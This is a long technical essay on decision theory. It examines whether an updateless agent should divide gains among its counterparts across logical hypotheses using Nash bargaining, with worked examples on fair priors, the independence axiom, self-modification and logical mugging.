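We can apply Nash's proof to these numbers. Scale invariance lets us measure the even counterpart's gain in units of 70 and the odd one's in units of 700, so the Nash point becomes (1, 1). Under any policy, the two rescaled gains add up to 2y, which is never more than 2. Suppose a larger, symmetrical bargaining problem includes these policies and others, but the parties' gains can still total at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require its solution to be (1, 1). Removing the extra options leaves (1, 1) available, so by contraction independence it is also the solution to the original problem. In the original units, this is (70, 700).

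Garrabrant finds the Nash solution attractive because, in the rescaled units, it maximizes the sum of the gains and also makes them equal. Someone who wants the greatest total and someone who wants the worst-off party to do as well as possible can therefore both accept this policy, though they may still disagree about whether these are the right units.

### Two other ways to divide the gains

Economists have proposed several rules besides Nash's, most of which drop one of his axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped contraction independence. As Kıbrıs explains, their rule gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. The even counterpart could gain at most 140, with x = 0.1 and y = 1, and the odd counterpart could gain at most about 933, with x = 1 and y = ⅔. Each can get 60 per cent of its maximum if x = 0.66 and y =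 1, which gives the even counterpart 84 and the odd counterpart 560.

A third approach gives both counterparts the same gain and makes it as large as possible. The gains are equal when 150 − 100x = 1,000x − 100, so x is about 0.227 and each counterpart gains about 127.

| Rule | x | y | Gain if even | Gain if odd | Product of gains | Expected utility at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1 | 50 | 900 | 45,000 | 475 |
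| Nash | 0.8 | 1 | 70 | 700 | 49,000 | 385 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.66 | 1 | 84 | 560 | 47,040 | 322 |
| Equal gains | 0.227 | 1 | 127 | 127 | about 16,200 | 127 |

Under all four rules, the odd counterpart gives up its full 100. The rules differ only in how much the even counterpart should give up for a much larger benefit to the other.

Removing options that would not have been chosen can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution. Suppose the predictor refuses any deal in which the even counterpart gives up less than half. Nash's rule still selects x = 0.8. But the even counterpart's best case has dropped from 140 to 100, so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule it gives up more, and x rises from 0.66 to about 0.78. Among people this can seem fair, because someone who had better prospects may reasonably expect a better deal. It is less clear why an agent dividing gains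 among its own counterparts should care about each one's best case under policies it was never going to adopt.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives another reason to prefer Nash's rule. He studies agents in parts of the universe that can't affect one another, who might still cooperate because their choices are correlated. When two of three parties have the same goal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can split a surplus evenly between the shared goal and the third party's. Nash's rule gives the shared goal two-thirds, which Treutlein considers right because two parties support it. But unlike two agents with the same goal, two hypotheses that always gain and lose together might just as well be one. The weighted version of Nash's rule is safer for such hypotheses, because counting them twice would be a mistake.

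The equal-gains rule is not scale-invariant. If we doubled all the even counterpart's numbers, x would rise from 0.227 to one third, even though neither party's preferences would have changed. Treutlein thinks an equal split makes sense only when the parties share a currency, such as money, that is worth the same to each of them. In that case, Nash's rule also divides the profit equally. Here it gives 70 and 700 because the counterparts can't transfer gains to each other one for one. If they could, they would choose x = y = 1 for its total of 950 and take 475 each, so the Nash solution would also have the largest sum.

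### Why multiply when the counterparts share a utility function?

Ties aside, adding the gains satisfies all of Nash's axioms except scale invariance. The case for multiplying therefore depends on that axiom, which people usually defend by saying that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. Bill's 2 and Jack's 1 come from separate sets of preferences, and we couldn't learn how to convert between them from any choice that either man makes alone.

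The two counterparts in the digit example are one agent under two possible answers to a sum, with the same utility function in both cases, rather than separate people in this sense. To calculate its expected utility, the agent has to compare what it gets if the digit is even with what it gets if the digit is odd, much as a householder buying fire insurance weighs money after a fire against money in a year without one. If the agent's utility is the number of children it can vaccinate, moving from the ordinary updateless policy to the Nash one means vaccinating 20 more children if the digit is even and 200 fewer if it is odd. The agent considers both equally likely, so it is hard to see why it should want the change.

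Raising the stakes makes this worse. Suppose every unit that the even counterpart gives up brings the odd one 10,000 instead of 10. The even counterpart then gives slightly less under the Nash solution, with x falling from 0.8 to just over 0.75. This happens because the solution is scale-invariant. Beyond a certain point, multiplying the odd counterpart's benefits is like measuring them in smaller units, which doesn't affect the solution. The even counterpart now keeps 25 for itself, which deprives the odd one of about 250,000. We might call that a hard bargain between strangers, but it looks wasteful for an agent dealing with itself.

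Another possible reason to prefer the product to a sum is that it protects the weaker party. Treutlein objects to adding up utilities, even after rescaling them to have equal variance, because this can leave someone worse off than with no deal. In his example, one party gives up 1 so that another gains 3, and gets nothing back. But restricting the sum to outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as disagreement, an option Kıbrıs notes, would prevent this without a product. The restriction changes nothing in the digit example, since both counterparts gain at x = y = 1.

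Economists also support Nash's rule with models of haggling. In one that Kıbrıs describes, two people take turns making offers, and as they become more patient their agreement approaches the Nash solution. This model doesn't fit counterparts, which don't make offers or grow impatient. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution may be a natural focal point for agents who can't communicate, because it is simple and many lines of argument lead to it. That is a decent reason for his distant civilisations to use it, since they need to arrive at the same compromise independently. The agent in the digit example doesn't need a focal point, because it chooses a single policy and its counterparts follow it automatically.

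A better defence of scale invariance starts from the agent's doubts about its own logical prior. An expected-utility calculation uses a hypothesis's probability and utilities only as a product, so tripling every utility on the even side has the same effect as tripling the weight on even relative to odd. A rule that ignores the first change also ignores the second, so the agent needn't know how much weight each possibility deserves. This defence doesn't depend on any claim about comparing separate minds. It also fits the original reason for bargaining, which was that the weights depend on where the agent happened to stop calculating.

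But ignoring the weights goes too far. Few hundred-digit numbers are prime, yet the unweighted product treats "prime" and "not prime" equally. Using the probabilities as exponents restores the honest prior, but with a gentler effect. Suppose the probability of even in the digit example rises from 90 to 92 per cent. An agent that maximises expected utility switches from giving up everything on even to giving up nothing, because the threshold is 10/11. Under the weighted Nash rule, x only moves from 0.24 to about 0.21. An agent that is unsure of the second decimal place of its probabilities might prefer that steadiness. But near the threshold the two extreme policies have almost the same expected utility, so by the agent's own estimate a mistake there loses little. And one half for the parity of a distant digit is about as well supported as a logical probability gets, so distrust of the prior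 is a weak reason to lose 90 units of expected utility in the main example.

Demski says that the Nash solution has some particularly nice properties, but that he chose it "mostly out of habit" and that other options are worth considering.

### When the agent is unsure what it values

The old defence of scale invariance regains some force in Demski's case of rainbows and puppies. He scores a universe full of rainbows at 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies at 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to maximise. An agent that adds utilities needs the comparison between 100 and 90 to be meaningful. Under Nash's rule, rescaling all the puppy utilities so that the 90 became 9 or 9,000 would not change the bargain.

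Demski also thinks we can redescribe uncertainty about values as uncertainty about the right prior. We treat what people value as one more fact about the world and write a single utility function whose scores depend on that fact. Formally, the rainbow and puppy hypotheses then share a utility function, just as even and odd do. But the comparison between them is no better founded than before, because whoever wrote the function had to decide how many rainbows are worth a puppy. With the digit, the agent counts the same vaccinations in both cases, so nobody has to choose an exchange rate. Whether it makes sense to add utilities across hypotheses therefore depends on how the numbers were chosen, not just on whether the hypotheses share a utility function.

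Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it an advantage that the Nash rule needs no common unit of value across moral theories. But they tentatively prefer to rescale each theory's values, for instance to equal variance, and then add them. Incomparable values are a reason not to add the raw numbers, but they don't make it necessary to multiply, as the Nash rule does.

Two of their objections carry over to digits of pi. The first is that maximising the Nash product hedges against uncertainty about which theory is true, but not against ordinary chance. They describe a donor who can't decide whether poverty or animal welfare matters more. The Nash rule can recommend splitting the budget, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum as equally good, and they doubt that people who want to split would generally be happy with the coin. In the digit example, giving up 80 for certain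 on even is as good as an 80 per cent chance of giving up 100, so the compromise may be risky for everyone.

The second is that the outcome depends on how much the agent bargains over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to fund help for homeless people or work on preventing human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories that disagree about both choices, and the choice with far higher stakes is different for each theory. If the theories bargain over the choices separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each. If they bargain over both together, she follows each theory on the choice where its stakes are higher. In their figures, bargaining over both together gives each theory a score of 9, while the coin tosses give each an average of 0.

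The digit example has the same problem. If the hypotheses bargain over the two trades separately, neither trade goes ahead, because in each one the giver would only lose. Together, the trades bring gains of 70 and 700. The agent could in principle bargain over every decision it will ever face at once, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nobody can work with a model that large. An agent that adds up utilities under its honest prior accepts both trades, whether it considers them together or separately.

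## Is the bargaining agent still maximising expected utility?

Under the honest prior, the Nash policy in the digit example is worth 385 and the ordinary updateless policy 475. Demski nevertheless describes the agent in *Geometric UDT* as "VNM-rational", meaning that it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which characterise expected-utility maximisers. His reason is that the bargained policy is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility under some prior. That is true under fairly mild conditions, but the claim is weaker than it sounds because the prior depends on which options are available.

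### Finding weights to fit a policy

We can plot each available policy as a point on a graph, with its utility if the digit is even on one axis and its utility if the digit is odd on the other. Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper-right edge of the set of points. If the set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, we can draw a straight line through any Pareto-optimal policy that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives a weight for each axis, and no other policy has a higher total utility under those weights. With more than two hypotheses, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

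Without convexity, a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximise any weighted sum of the counterparts' utilities. Suppose an agent has only three policies, which give the even and odd counterparts (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The last is Pareto-optimal, because each of the others is worse for one counterpart. But if the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is ½ or more, so either (10, 0) or (0, 10) scores at least 5, while (4, 4) scores only 4. If the agent may also toss a coin between the first two policies, it can give each counterpart an expected 5, and (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal. Allowing lotteries always makes the set of expected payoffs convex. The digit example doesn't need lotteries, since x and y can take any value from 0 to 1.

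Statisticians know this result as the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A statistician must choose a rule for acting on data without knowing which of several states the world is in. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose there are finitely many states, the choice of rule doesn't affect which state is true, and the statistician may choose between rules at random. Then every admissible rule maximises expected utility under some prior over the states. A rule for acting on data is a policy, and if we treat hypotheses as states, an admissible rule is a Pareto-optimal policy.

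John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem applies to a group whose members each rank lotteries in line with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It assumes that the group's own ranking also obeys the axioms, that everyone agrees on the chances in each lottery, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also sides with any member whose preference nobody opposes, we can take all the weights to be positive.

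In *Complete Class* (2018), Demski considers complete-class arguments a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the usual axioms or Dutch books, and shows that similar arguments support utilitarianism in social choice. He hoped the analogy between the two subjects would help explain how a collection of agent-like parts can come to act as one agent.

cousin_it, who had worked on this problem some years earlier, discussed it with Demski in 2018. cousin_it's version does without probabilities. Each agent has a utility function over "combined outcomes", which specify what happens in every possible world at once. If two agents have functions U and V, any Pareto-optimal way of merging them behaves like a single agent with the function aU + bV. But cousin_it added that the theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b". Nash's rule is one way to choose them.

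Wald's complete class theorem and Harsanyi's theorem give different support to an agent that uses Nash's rule. Wald's guarantees only that some weights fit a given choice from a given set of options. Harsanyi's guarantees a single set of weights for every choice the group might face, but it assumes that the group's ranking obeys the expected utility axioms. Demski relies on Wald's theorem, so he can claim a prior for each bargain, but not yet the same prior for all of them.

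### Working out the fair prior

Demski calls the prior that fits the bargain the fair prior, to distinguish it from the agent's honest prior. It is easy to calculate. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two parties' gains under the Nash policy. If a small change in policy alters them by d₁ and d₂, the product changes by a fraction of about

d₁/g₁ + d₂/g₂

At the Nash policy, no available change makes this positive, because the product is already at its maximum. The policy therefore also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. A distant policy can't have a higher weighted sum either, because by convexity the agent could then take a small step towards it and raise the product. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities.

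In the digit example, the gains are 70 and 700. The weights are in the ratio 1/70 to 1/700, or 10 to 1, so the fair prior gives even a probability of 10/11 and odd 1/11. We can check this by calculating the expected utility of an arbitrary policy under these weights:

(10/11)(150y − 100x) + (1/11)(1,000x − 100y) = 1,400y/11

This is highest when y = 1, as in the Nash policy, and doesn't depend on x. Under the fair prior, the policy is worth about 127 whether the agent gives up 80 on even, nothing or everything. The Nash policy maximises expected utility, but so do many others, including one with x = 0, which leaves the odd counterpart 100 worse off than if there had been no deal. Someone who knew only the fair prior couldn't work out which policy the parties had agreed on.

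Dai had noticed a related problem on an older mailing list. He imagined one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 unit if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. If they merged into an AI that added up their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the worse prospects would therefore refuse to merge. A reader suggested that they toss a coin they both trust and build an AI that pursues the winner's goal. This deal seems sensible, but an expected-utility maximiser never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results, so an AI that added the utilities would at best be indifferent to the toss.

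The fair prior also changes with the options. Suppose each unit that the even counterpart gives up now brings the odd one 20 instead of 10, so that the odd counterpart's utility is 2,000x − 100y. With y = 1, the product is

(150 − 100x)(2,000x − 100) = −200,000x² + 310,000x − 15,000

which peaks at x = 310,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.775. The gains are now 72.5 and 1,450, in the ratio 1 to 20, so the fair prior gives even 20/21 and odd 1/21.

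| Units the odd counterpart gets for each unit given up on even | Nash x | Gain if even | Gain if odd | Fair prior for even | Nash policy's expected utility at 50–50 | Ordinary updateless policy's expected utility at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 70 | 700 | 10/11 | 385 | 475 |
| 20 | 0.775 | 72.5 | 1,450 | 20/21 | 761.25 | 975 |

No fixed prior fits both choices, because an expected-utility maximiser stops partway only if it is indifferent, and the two problems require different probabilities for that. An agent that assigned probability 10/11 to even in the higher-stakes version would give up everything on even, since for each unit given up it would lose 10/11 of a unit in expectation and gain 20/11. An agent that assigned probability 20/21 to even in the original version would give up nothing. The bargaining agent's fair prior for odd falls by almost half when the predictor's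 generosity doubles, although the change is not evidence about pi.

Changing the honest prior may not change the fair prior. If Nash's rule uses the honest probabilities as exponents, raising the honest probability of even from 50 to 90 per cent makes the agent give up much less on even. x falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and the gains become 126 for the even counterpart and 140 for the odd one. The weights are each probability divided by the corresponding gain, 0.9/126 and 0.1/140, which are again in the ratio 10 to 1. The ratio stays the same because, with this predictor, the odd counterpart gains 10 for every 1 the even counterpart loses. Any policy that stops partway along that trade will appear to have a fair prior of 10/11 on even.

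The fair prior therefore does not represent the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent's Nash policy is held fixed and it is offered a small ticket that gives the even counterpart 1 and takes 9 from the odd one. The ticket raises the product of the gains from 70 × 700 = 49,000 to 71 × 691 = 49,061, so the agent accepts it. The agent still thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, so it expects the ticket to lose 4 on average. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its bets would wrongly conclude that it was fairly sure the digit was even.

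### The independence axiom

Independence is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that causes trouble here. It requires anyone who prefers lottery B to lottery A to also prefer a mixture of B and any lottery C to a mixture of A and C in the same proportions. Garrabrant gives up this axiom in his work on geometric rationality.

The digit example shows how the Nash product violates the independence axiom. With y fixed at 1, the policy x = 1 has a product of 45,000 and x = 0.2 has a product of 130 × 100 = 13,000, so the Nash rule ranks x = 1 higher. If the agent instead uses a weighted coin that selects x = 1 with probability 3/4 and x = 0.2 otherwise, the expected gains are 70 and 700. The coin's product is therefore 49,000, and the Nash rule ranks it above both policies. Under independence, the coin should rank below x = 1, because it replaces a quarter of the probability of x = 1 with a worse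 policy.

Demski's claim that his agent is VNM-rational holds for the policy produced by a single bargain. If a Geometric UDT agent bargains only once, over everything it will ever do, then all its later conduct fits a single fair prior, and no observer will see it break the axiom. Garrabrant's rejection of the axiom concerns how an agent ranks lotteries, including ones it never gets to choose. Demski's agent does not pick its policy using an expected-utility ranking, so "VNM-rational" describes the agent's conduct better than its preferences.

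Garrabrant defends breaking the axiom with the example of a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only options they would go to Boston. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California next week. He would love to move there, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta otherwise, because Bob already benefits so much in the likelier case.

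To see how a product rule gives this result, suppose that Bob's gains are 1 for Atlanta, 4 for Boston and 20 for California, and Alice's are 3, 1 and 1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Bob's expected gain | Alice's expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 16.2 | 1.4 | 22.68 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 16.8 | 1 | 16.8 |

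They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but when they add the same chance of California to each option, they prefer the one with Atlanta. This violates the independence axiom.

The usual warning is that someone can exploit such people. For example, someone could let the couple choose the plan with Atlanta in it, tell them there is no offer, and then charge them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they are being updateless and still take the California worlds into account after learning that they aren't in one. One reader objected that they could do better with a kind of insurance, in which Bob gets Boston and more than compensates Alice for it. Garrabrant agreed that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other afterwards. He had chosen a large decision as his example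 because compensation would be difficult.

Another reader said that the example doesn't count against independence. The couple's joint utility can depend on whether the offer came, using Bob's utilities if it did and Alice's if it didn't. The couple then maximises expected utility in the ordinary way and still goes to Atlanta when there is no offer.

This works for the plan Garrabrant describes, but not once the odds change. Suppose the chance of an offer had been 1 per cent instead of 80, with the other numbers above unchanged. The plan with Boston as the fallback then has a product of 4.16 and the one with Atlanta about 3.55, so without an offer the couple goes to Boston. A function that ranks the cities based only on whether the offer came can't put Atlanta first in one case and Boston first in the other, since no offer came in either. The couple's utility would have to depend on how likely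 the offer had been. The digit example has the same problem, since some prior fits each choice but no single prior fits both.

We could preserve independence by writing the odds into the description of each outcome, so that "Atlanta after an 80 per cent chance of California" and "Atlanta after a 1 per cent chance" can have different utilities. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for giving up the axiom, objects that if we may put anything we like into an outcome, the axiom no longer rules out any pattern of choices. This objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the fair prior, because anyone allowed to choose a new prior for every set of options can describe nearly any efficient agent as an expected-utility maximiser.

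A third reader thought the disagreement was partly about naming. He cited Harsanyi's theorem and said that Nash's rule is a good way for a group to make decisions, but that we shouldn't call the results the group's preferences. Garrabrant had asked another critic why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. The distinction between a procedure and preferences seems useful for a Geometric UDT agent, which uses bargaining to pick a policy and doesn't need to treat the Nash product as a measure of what it wants.

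The essay on independence makes a more ambitious argument, concluding that the most coherent agents may be the ones that break the independence axiom. It draws on a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each stage, bases its choice only on what is still possible. An agent can avoid exploitation if it still carries out its plans but also takes into account possibilities that have been ruled out. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, and updateless agents do something very similar. The essay also quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant calls expected-utility maximisation a mistake and says that every argument for it that he knows of assumes people stop caring about the worlds their observations rule out.

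That goes further than Hammond's result supports. Dai's updateless agent considers outcomes that are no longer possible, but it obeys independence because it ranks whole policies by expected utility under a fixed prior. It still pays in counterfactual mugging. Updateless choice therefore removes one argument for the independence axiom but gives no reason to break it. The couple break it because they want to be fair to each other, and it isn't obvious that an agent owes its counterparts the same fairness.

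### Would an agent choose to become a negotiator?

One popular argument for updateless choice is that agents would adopt it if they could. A commenter on *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* describes someone who expects to think better in future but fears that their future self will update and then act against their present preferences. This person can't write a detailed policy now, since their future self will be better able to find the best decision, so they should make themselves updateless and leave the details for later.

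The same test raises a problem for bargaining. Before it knows the digit, an agent with a 50–50 honest prior can compare three designs for its future self. The updateful design is worth 0, the Nash bargainer 385 and the ordinary updateless design 475. The agent would rather become a Nash bargainer than stay updateful, but it would give up as much as 90 units to become an ordinary updateless agent instead of a bargainer. If the stakes are doubled, it would give up almost 214.

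Demski answers this question for uncertainty about values, not about digits. A reader of his post argued that a machine should simply maximise expected utility given its uncertainty about what people want. Demski replied that his reasoning had a "somewhat frequentist flavor". Frequentist statisticians look for methods with guarantees that hold whatever an unknown quantity turns out to be, and he wanted a similar guarantee with respect to our true values. He thinks we know that Geometric UDT is better by those values even though we don't know what they are.

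Whether that is right depends on which policy we compare the Nash policy with. The digit example supports his claim when the comparison is with the updateful policy, since the Nash policy gains 70 if the digit is even and 700 if it is odd. Compared with the ordinary updateless policy, it gains 20 in one case and loses 200 in the other, so a gain isn't guaranteed. An agent that refused to assign probabilities to the hypotheses might still prefer the Nash policy. Demski mentions this kind of uncertainty as a possible justification, but says it isn't the argument he was making.

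Perhaps an agent shouldn't have to win the approval of a different kind of agent. A weaker requirement, called tiling, is that a negotiator should want to remain one. In the simplest theorem of *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once to maximise expected utility under a fixed prior. They assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, so nothing in its surroundings punishes it for how it thinks. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and so has the same value. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

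The proof doesn't depend on the agent adding up utilities. If outward behaviour determines the expected utility under each hypothesis, and the disagreement point is fixed, then behaviour also determines the product of the gains. A Nash bargainer that chooses its whole policy at once therefore has no reason to rewrite itself either. Given a choice between the two designs, each agent would keep its own. The ordinary updateless agent's design wins by 475 to 385 on expected utility, and the Nash bargainer's wins by 49,000 to 45,000 on the product of the gains. This kind of self-endorsement is too easy to achieve to be a reason for choosing one design over the other.

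Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with the theorem, because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation has no later decisions to trust. They therefore prove further results, under stronger assumptions, for an agent that chooses one response at a time. For the most realistic of these, they assume that each act of self-modification changes only one response, that the agent expects its separately chosen responses to fit together, and that it can judge how good its best later act will be without knowing which act that is. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you have found it.

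A negotiator that chose one response at a time would fail that last condition in the digit example. It can get stuck conceding nothing on either side, as the hypotheses do when they bargain over the two trades separately, and it would then choose to rewrite itself to negotiate over both responses together. An agent that adds utilities under the 50–50 prior has no such reason to change.

There is also some doubt about whether updateless agents of any kind would endorse their own theory. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Lukas Finnveden examines evidential decision theory (EDT), which tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the world. He imagines two agents who must each build a successor. Each successor can then pay $1 so that the other side receives $10. Each parent can build either a machine that never pays or an updateless EDT agent, and thinks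 the other parent is equally likely to build either. The parents' choices aren't evidence about each other, but two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike.

An updateless successor pays, because its paying is strong evidence that the other side's successor, if also updateless, pays too. It values paying at about ½ × $10 − $1 = $4, and refusing at roughly nothing. But its parent sees no connection between what it builds and what the other side's successor does. The parent therefore expects the same chance of receiving $10 either way, and a successor that pays would only lose $1, so it builds one that refuses. Finnveden takes this to show that EDT would not choose updateless EDT as its successor, at least when nobody can predict or observe anyone else's choice.

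In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he suggested that the argument extends to updateless agents choosing their own successors. A person who decides how to program an AI is probably correlated mostly with other people, he said, while the superintelligence that the AI becomes a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences. The earlier agent wouldn't want the later one to act on correlations that the earlier one didn't share. Demski replied that every tiling result needs assumptions, and that one could rule out this case by assuming that deciding now to act later has the same correlations as acting later. He accepted that this was a big assumption, but thought that updateless decision theory would need something like it.

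Finnveden's worry matters for the general claim that rational agents would make themselves updateless and stay that way. It doesn't arise in the digit example, where one agent chooses once and nobody else's successor is involved. Without the general claim, the bargain also loses some of its motivation, because an agent free to update on the digit has no trade-off to settle.

### Facts that depend on what one believes

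The theorems about weighted sums assume that an agent's choice doesn't affect which hypothesis is true. Garrabrant has argued that the usual case for probability relies on a similar assumption, which often fails.

He pictures the world as a network of facts joined by arrows, with the agent as one of the points. The agent observes the facts in its past, which have a path leading to it, and controls the facts in its future, which have a path leading from it, though not always in ways it would like. If there is no path in either direction, he calls the fact "space-like separated" from the agent, a physics term for events that can't influence each other. The order is logical, so even a battle long ago counts as space-like separated if it has had no effect on the agent's thoughts or observations.

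One defence of probability is itself a Pareto argument. If an agent's degrees of confidence break the probability laws, it could switch to others that predict better in every possible world. This makes sense for space-like separated facts, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. Garrabrant's counterexample is a sentence whose truth depends on what the agent believes, "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." Suppose the agent pays a penalty equal to the square of the gap between its probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If it assigns 0.4, the sentence is true and the penalty is 0.36. If it assigns 0.6, the sentence is false and the penalty is also 0.36. The penalty is lowest, at 0.25, when the agent assigns exactly 1/2, which makes the sentence false. An agent that knows it assigns 1/2 can tell that the sentence is false, but lowering its probability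 to 0 would make the sentence true and raise the penalty to 1.

An agent can't compare its options world by world here, because changing its belief changes which world it is in. Garrabrant concludes that our reasons for liking probability don't apply to facts in our future. He suggests that this may be why logical inductors, which can reason about sentences like this one, don't seem entirely Bayesian.

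The parity of a digit of pi doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. It is space-like separated from an agent that hasn't computed it, so the weighted-sum theorem applies to a bargain between the world where the digit is even and the world where it is odd. The predictor's conclusion about the agent, however, depends on the agent's policy, because the predictor reaches it by working out that policy. If the hypothesis "the predictor expects the agent to pay" were one of the bargainers, the agent's choice would make it true or false, and there would be no fixed set of states over which to define a fair prior.

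When Demski raised Garrabrant's argument in the 2018 exchange, cousin_it thought both of them overestimated the usefulness of probabilities, and preferred to work with utilities over combined outcomes. Demski didn't think this avoided the difficulty. He said the case for the weights still rests on Pareto arguments, whether the weights represent probability, concern or plain utility, and it was unclear whether such arguments make sense when sentences can refer to the agent's own reasoning. He thought bargaining might suggest an alternative, because agents with different ideas of fairness sometimes cooperate on terms that aren't Pareto-optimal so that neither can exploit the other. This might be a model for agents that have good reason to turn down some Pareto improvements. A Geometric UDT agent that bargained this way would lose its guarantee of a fair prior, because that guarantee depends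 on reaching a Pareto-optimal policy.

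## Would the bargaining agent pay in logical mugging?

An ordinary updateless agent pays in logical mugging, because a one-half chance of $10,000 outweighs a one-half chance of losing $100. A Nash bargainer might pay, refuse, or pay only some of the time, depending on which hypotheses are included in the bargain and what each gets if they fail to agree. The calculations below are our own, except for one that Demski sketched, and they count each dollar as one unit of utility.

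### A seat for each parity, or one seat for both

Suppose the agent's counterparts in the "even" and "odd" worlds bargain with each other, and that the agent follows the updateful policy if they disagree, as in Geometric UDT. An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega, so each counterpart gets $0 without an agreement. If the agent pays, the odd counterpart gains $10,000 and the even one loses $100. Nash's rule only considers policies that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, so the even counterpart in effect has a veto, and the agent refuses to pay.

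Paying with a small probability doesn't solve this problem. If the agent pays with probability q and Omega scales its reward to match, the even counterpart still loses an expected $100q. A larger prize doesn't help either, because the even counterpart would still lose $100 if Omega offered a billion dollars on odd. Demski had conceded that the counterpart that pays gets nothing in return, and under his later rule that is enough for the agent to refuse. This is awkward for anyone who adopted updateless choice because they thought an agent should pay.

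If both parities instead share a single seat, the agent's beliefs about the digit stay the same, but the hypothesis in that seat assigns equal probability to even and odd. Paying then has an expected gain of $4,950 and no other party can object, so the agent pays. With one seat, the Nash product is a single expected gain, so the bargainer behaves exactly like an ordinary updateless agent.

The even and odd counterparts can also agree to pay when they have separate seats, if the even counterpart gets something in return. Suppose a second predictor runs Omega's game with the parities swapped. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on odd. An agent that pays both predictors gives up $100 and receives $10,000 whichever parity is true. Each counterpart gains $9,900, and no other policy gives a higher product of gains. There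 is a good case for paying here even without bargaining, because the agent ends up richer in the world it is actually in.

The second predictor can be far less generous than this. Let R be what it pays on even, and let x be the probability that the agent pays Omega. The agent always pays the second predictor. The even counterpart then gains R − 100x and the odd one gains 10,000x − 100, and the product is highest at

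x = (R + 1)/200

for any R between 1 and 199. If R is $150, the agent pays Omega with probability 0.755. If R is $199 or more, it pays for certain.

### Ten muggings and a thousand dollars

Demski's Omega comes back every week with the same coin or the same digit. Suppose the agent starts with $1,000 whatever the digit is, and Omega makes ten offers that all depend on one digit. If the agent's policy is to accept n of them, the even counterpart ends up with 1,000 − 100n dollars and the odd counterpart with 1,000 + 10,000n dollars.

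The expected wealth at even odds is 1,000 + 4,950n, so an agent that maximises it accepts all ten offers. A Nash bargainer with the updateful policy as its disagreement point accepts none, because each party already has $1,000 without a deal and the even counterpart can only lose. But suppose the parties would be left with nothing at all if they failed to agree. Each party's gain is then its whole final wealth, and the agent stops halfway:

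| Offers accepted | Wealth if even | Wealth if odd | Product | Expected wealth at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $900 | $11,000 | 9,900,000 | $5,950 |
| 4 | $600 | $41,000 | 24,600,000 | $20,800 |
| 5 | $500 | $51,000 | 25,500,000 | $25,750 |
| 6 | $400 | $61,000 | 24,400,000 | $30,700 |
| 10 | $0 | $101,000 | 0 | $50,500 |

Demski did a similar calculation in a footnote to his 2024 essay, with five muggings on one coin, $500 to start with and a disagreement point of zero. His agent accepts two of the muggings. That is correct by a narrow margin, since accepting two gives a product of 6.15 million and accepting three gives 6.1 million. He called the analysis hand-wavy, but it supports his suggestion that a probability reached by bargaining should depend on the size of the stakes.

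Some readers doubted that the repetition mattered, since Omega could appear once and ask for a recurring payment or a larger one. This is mostly right when every offer depends on the same digit, because ten requests for $100 amount to one request for $1,000 that the agent may meet in part. But the outcome can change a good deal if the agent can't pay in part. Suppose Omega demands $900 or nothing, against a prize of $90,000. Paying gives a product of 100 × 91,000 = 9.1 million and refusing gives 1 million, so the agent pays. It would accept any all-or-nothing demand below $990 if the prize were still 100 times the demand. An agent that would choose to give up half its money can therefore lose nearly all of it when the demand is all-or-nothing, unless it can toss a coin to decide whether to pay and have Omega reward it in proportion to its chance of paying.

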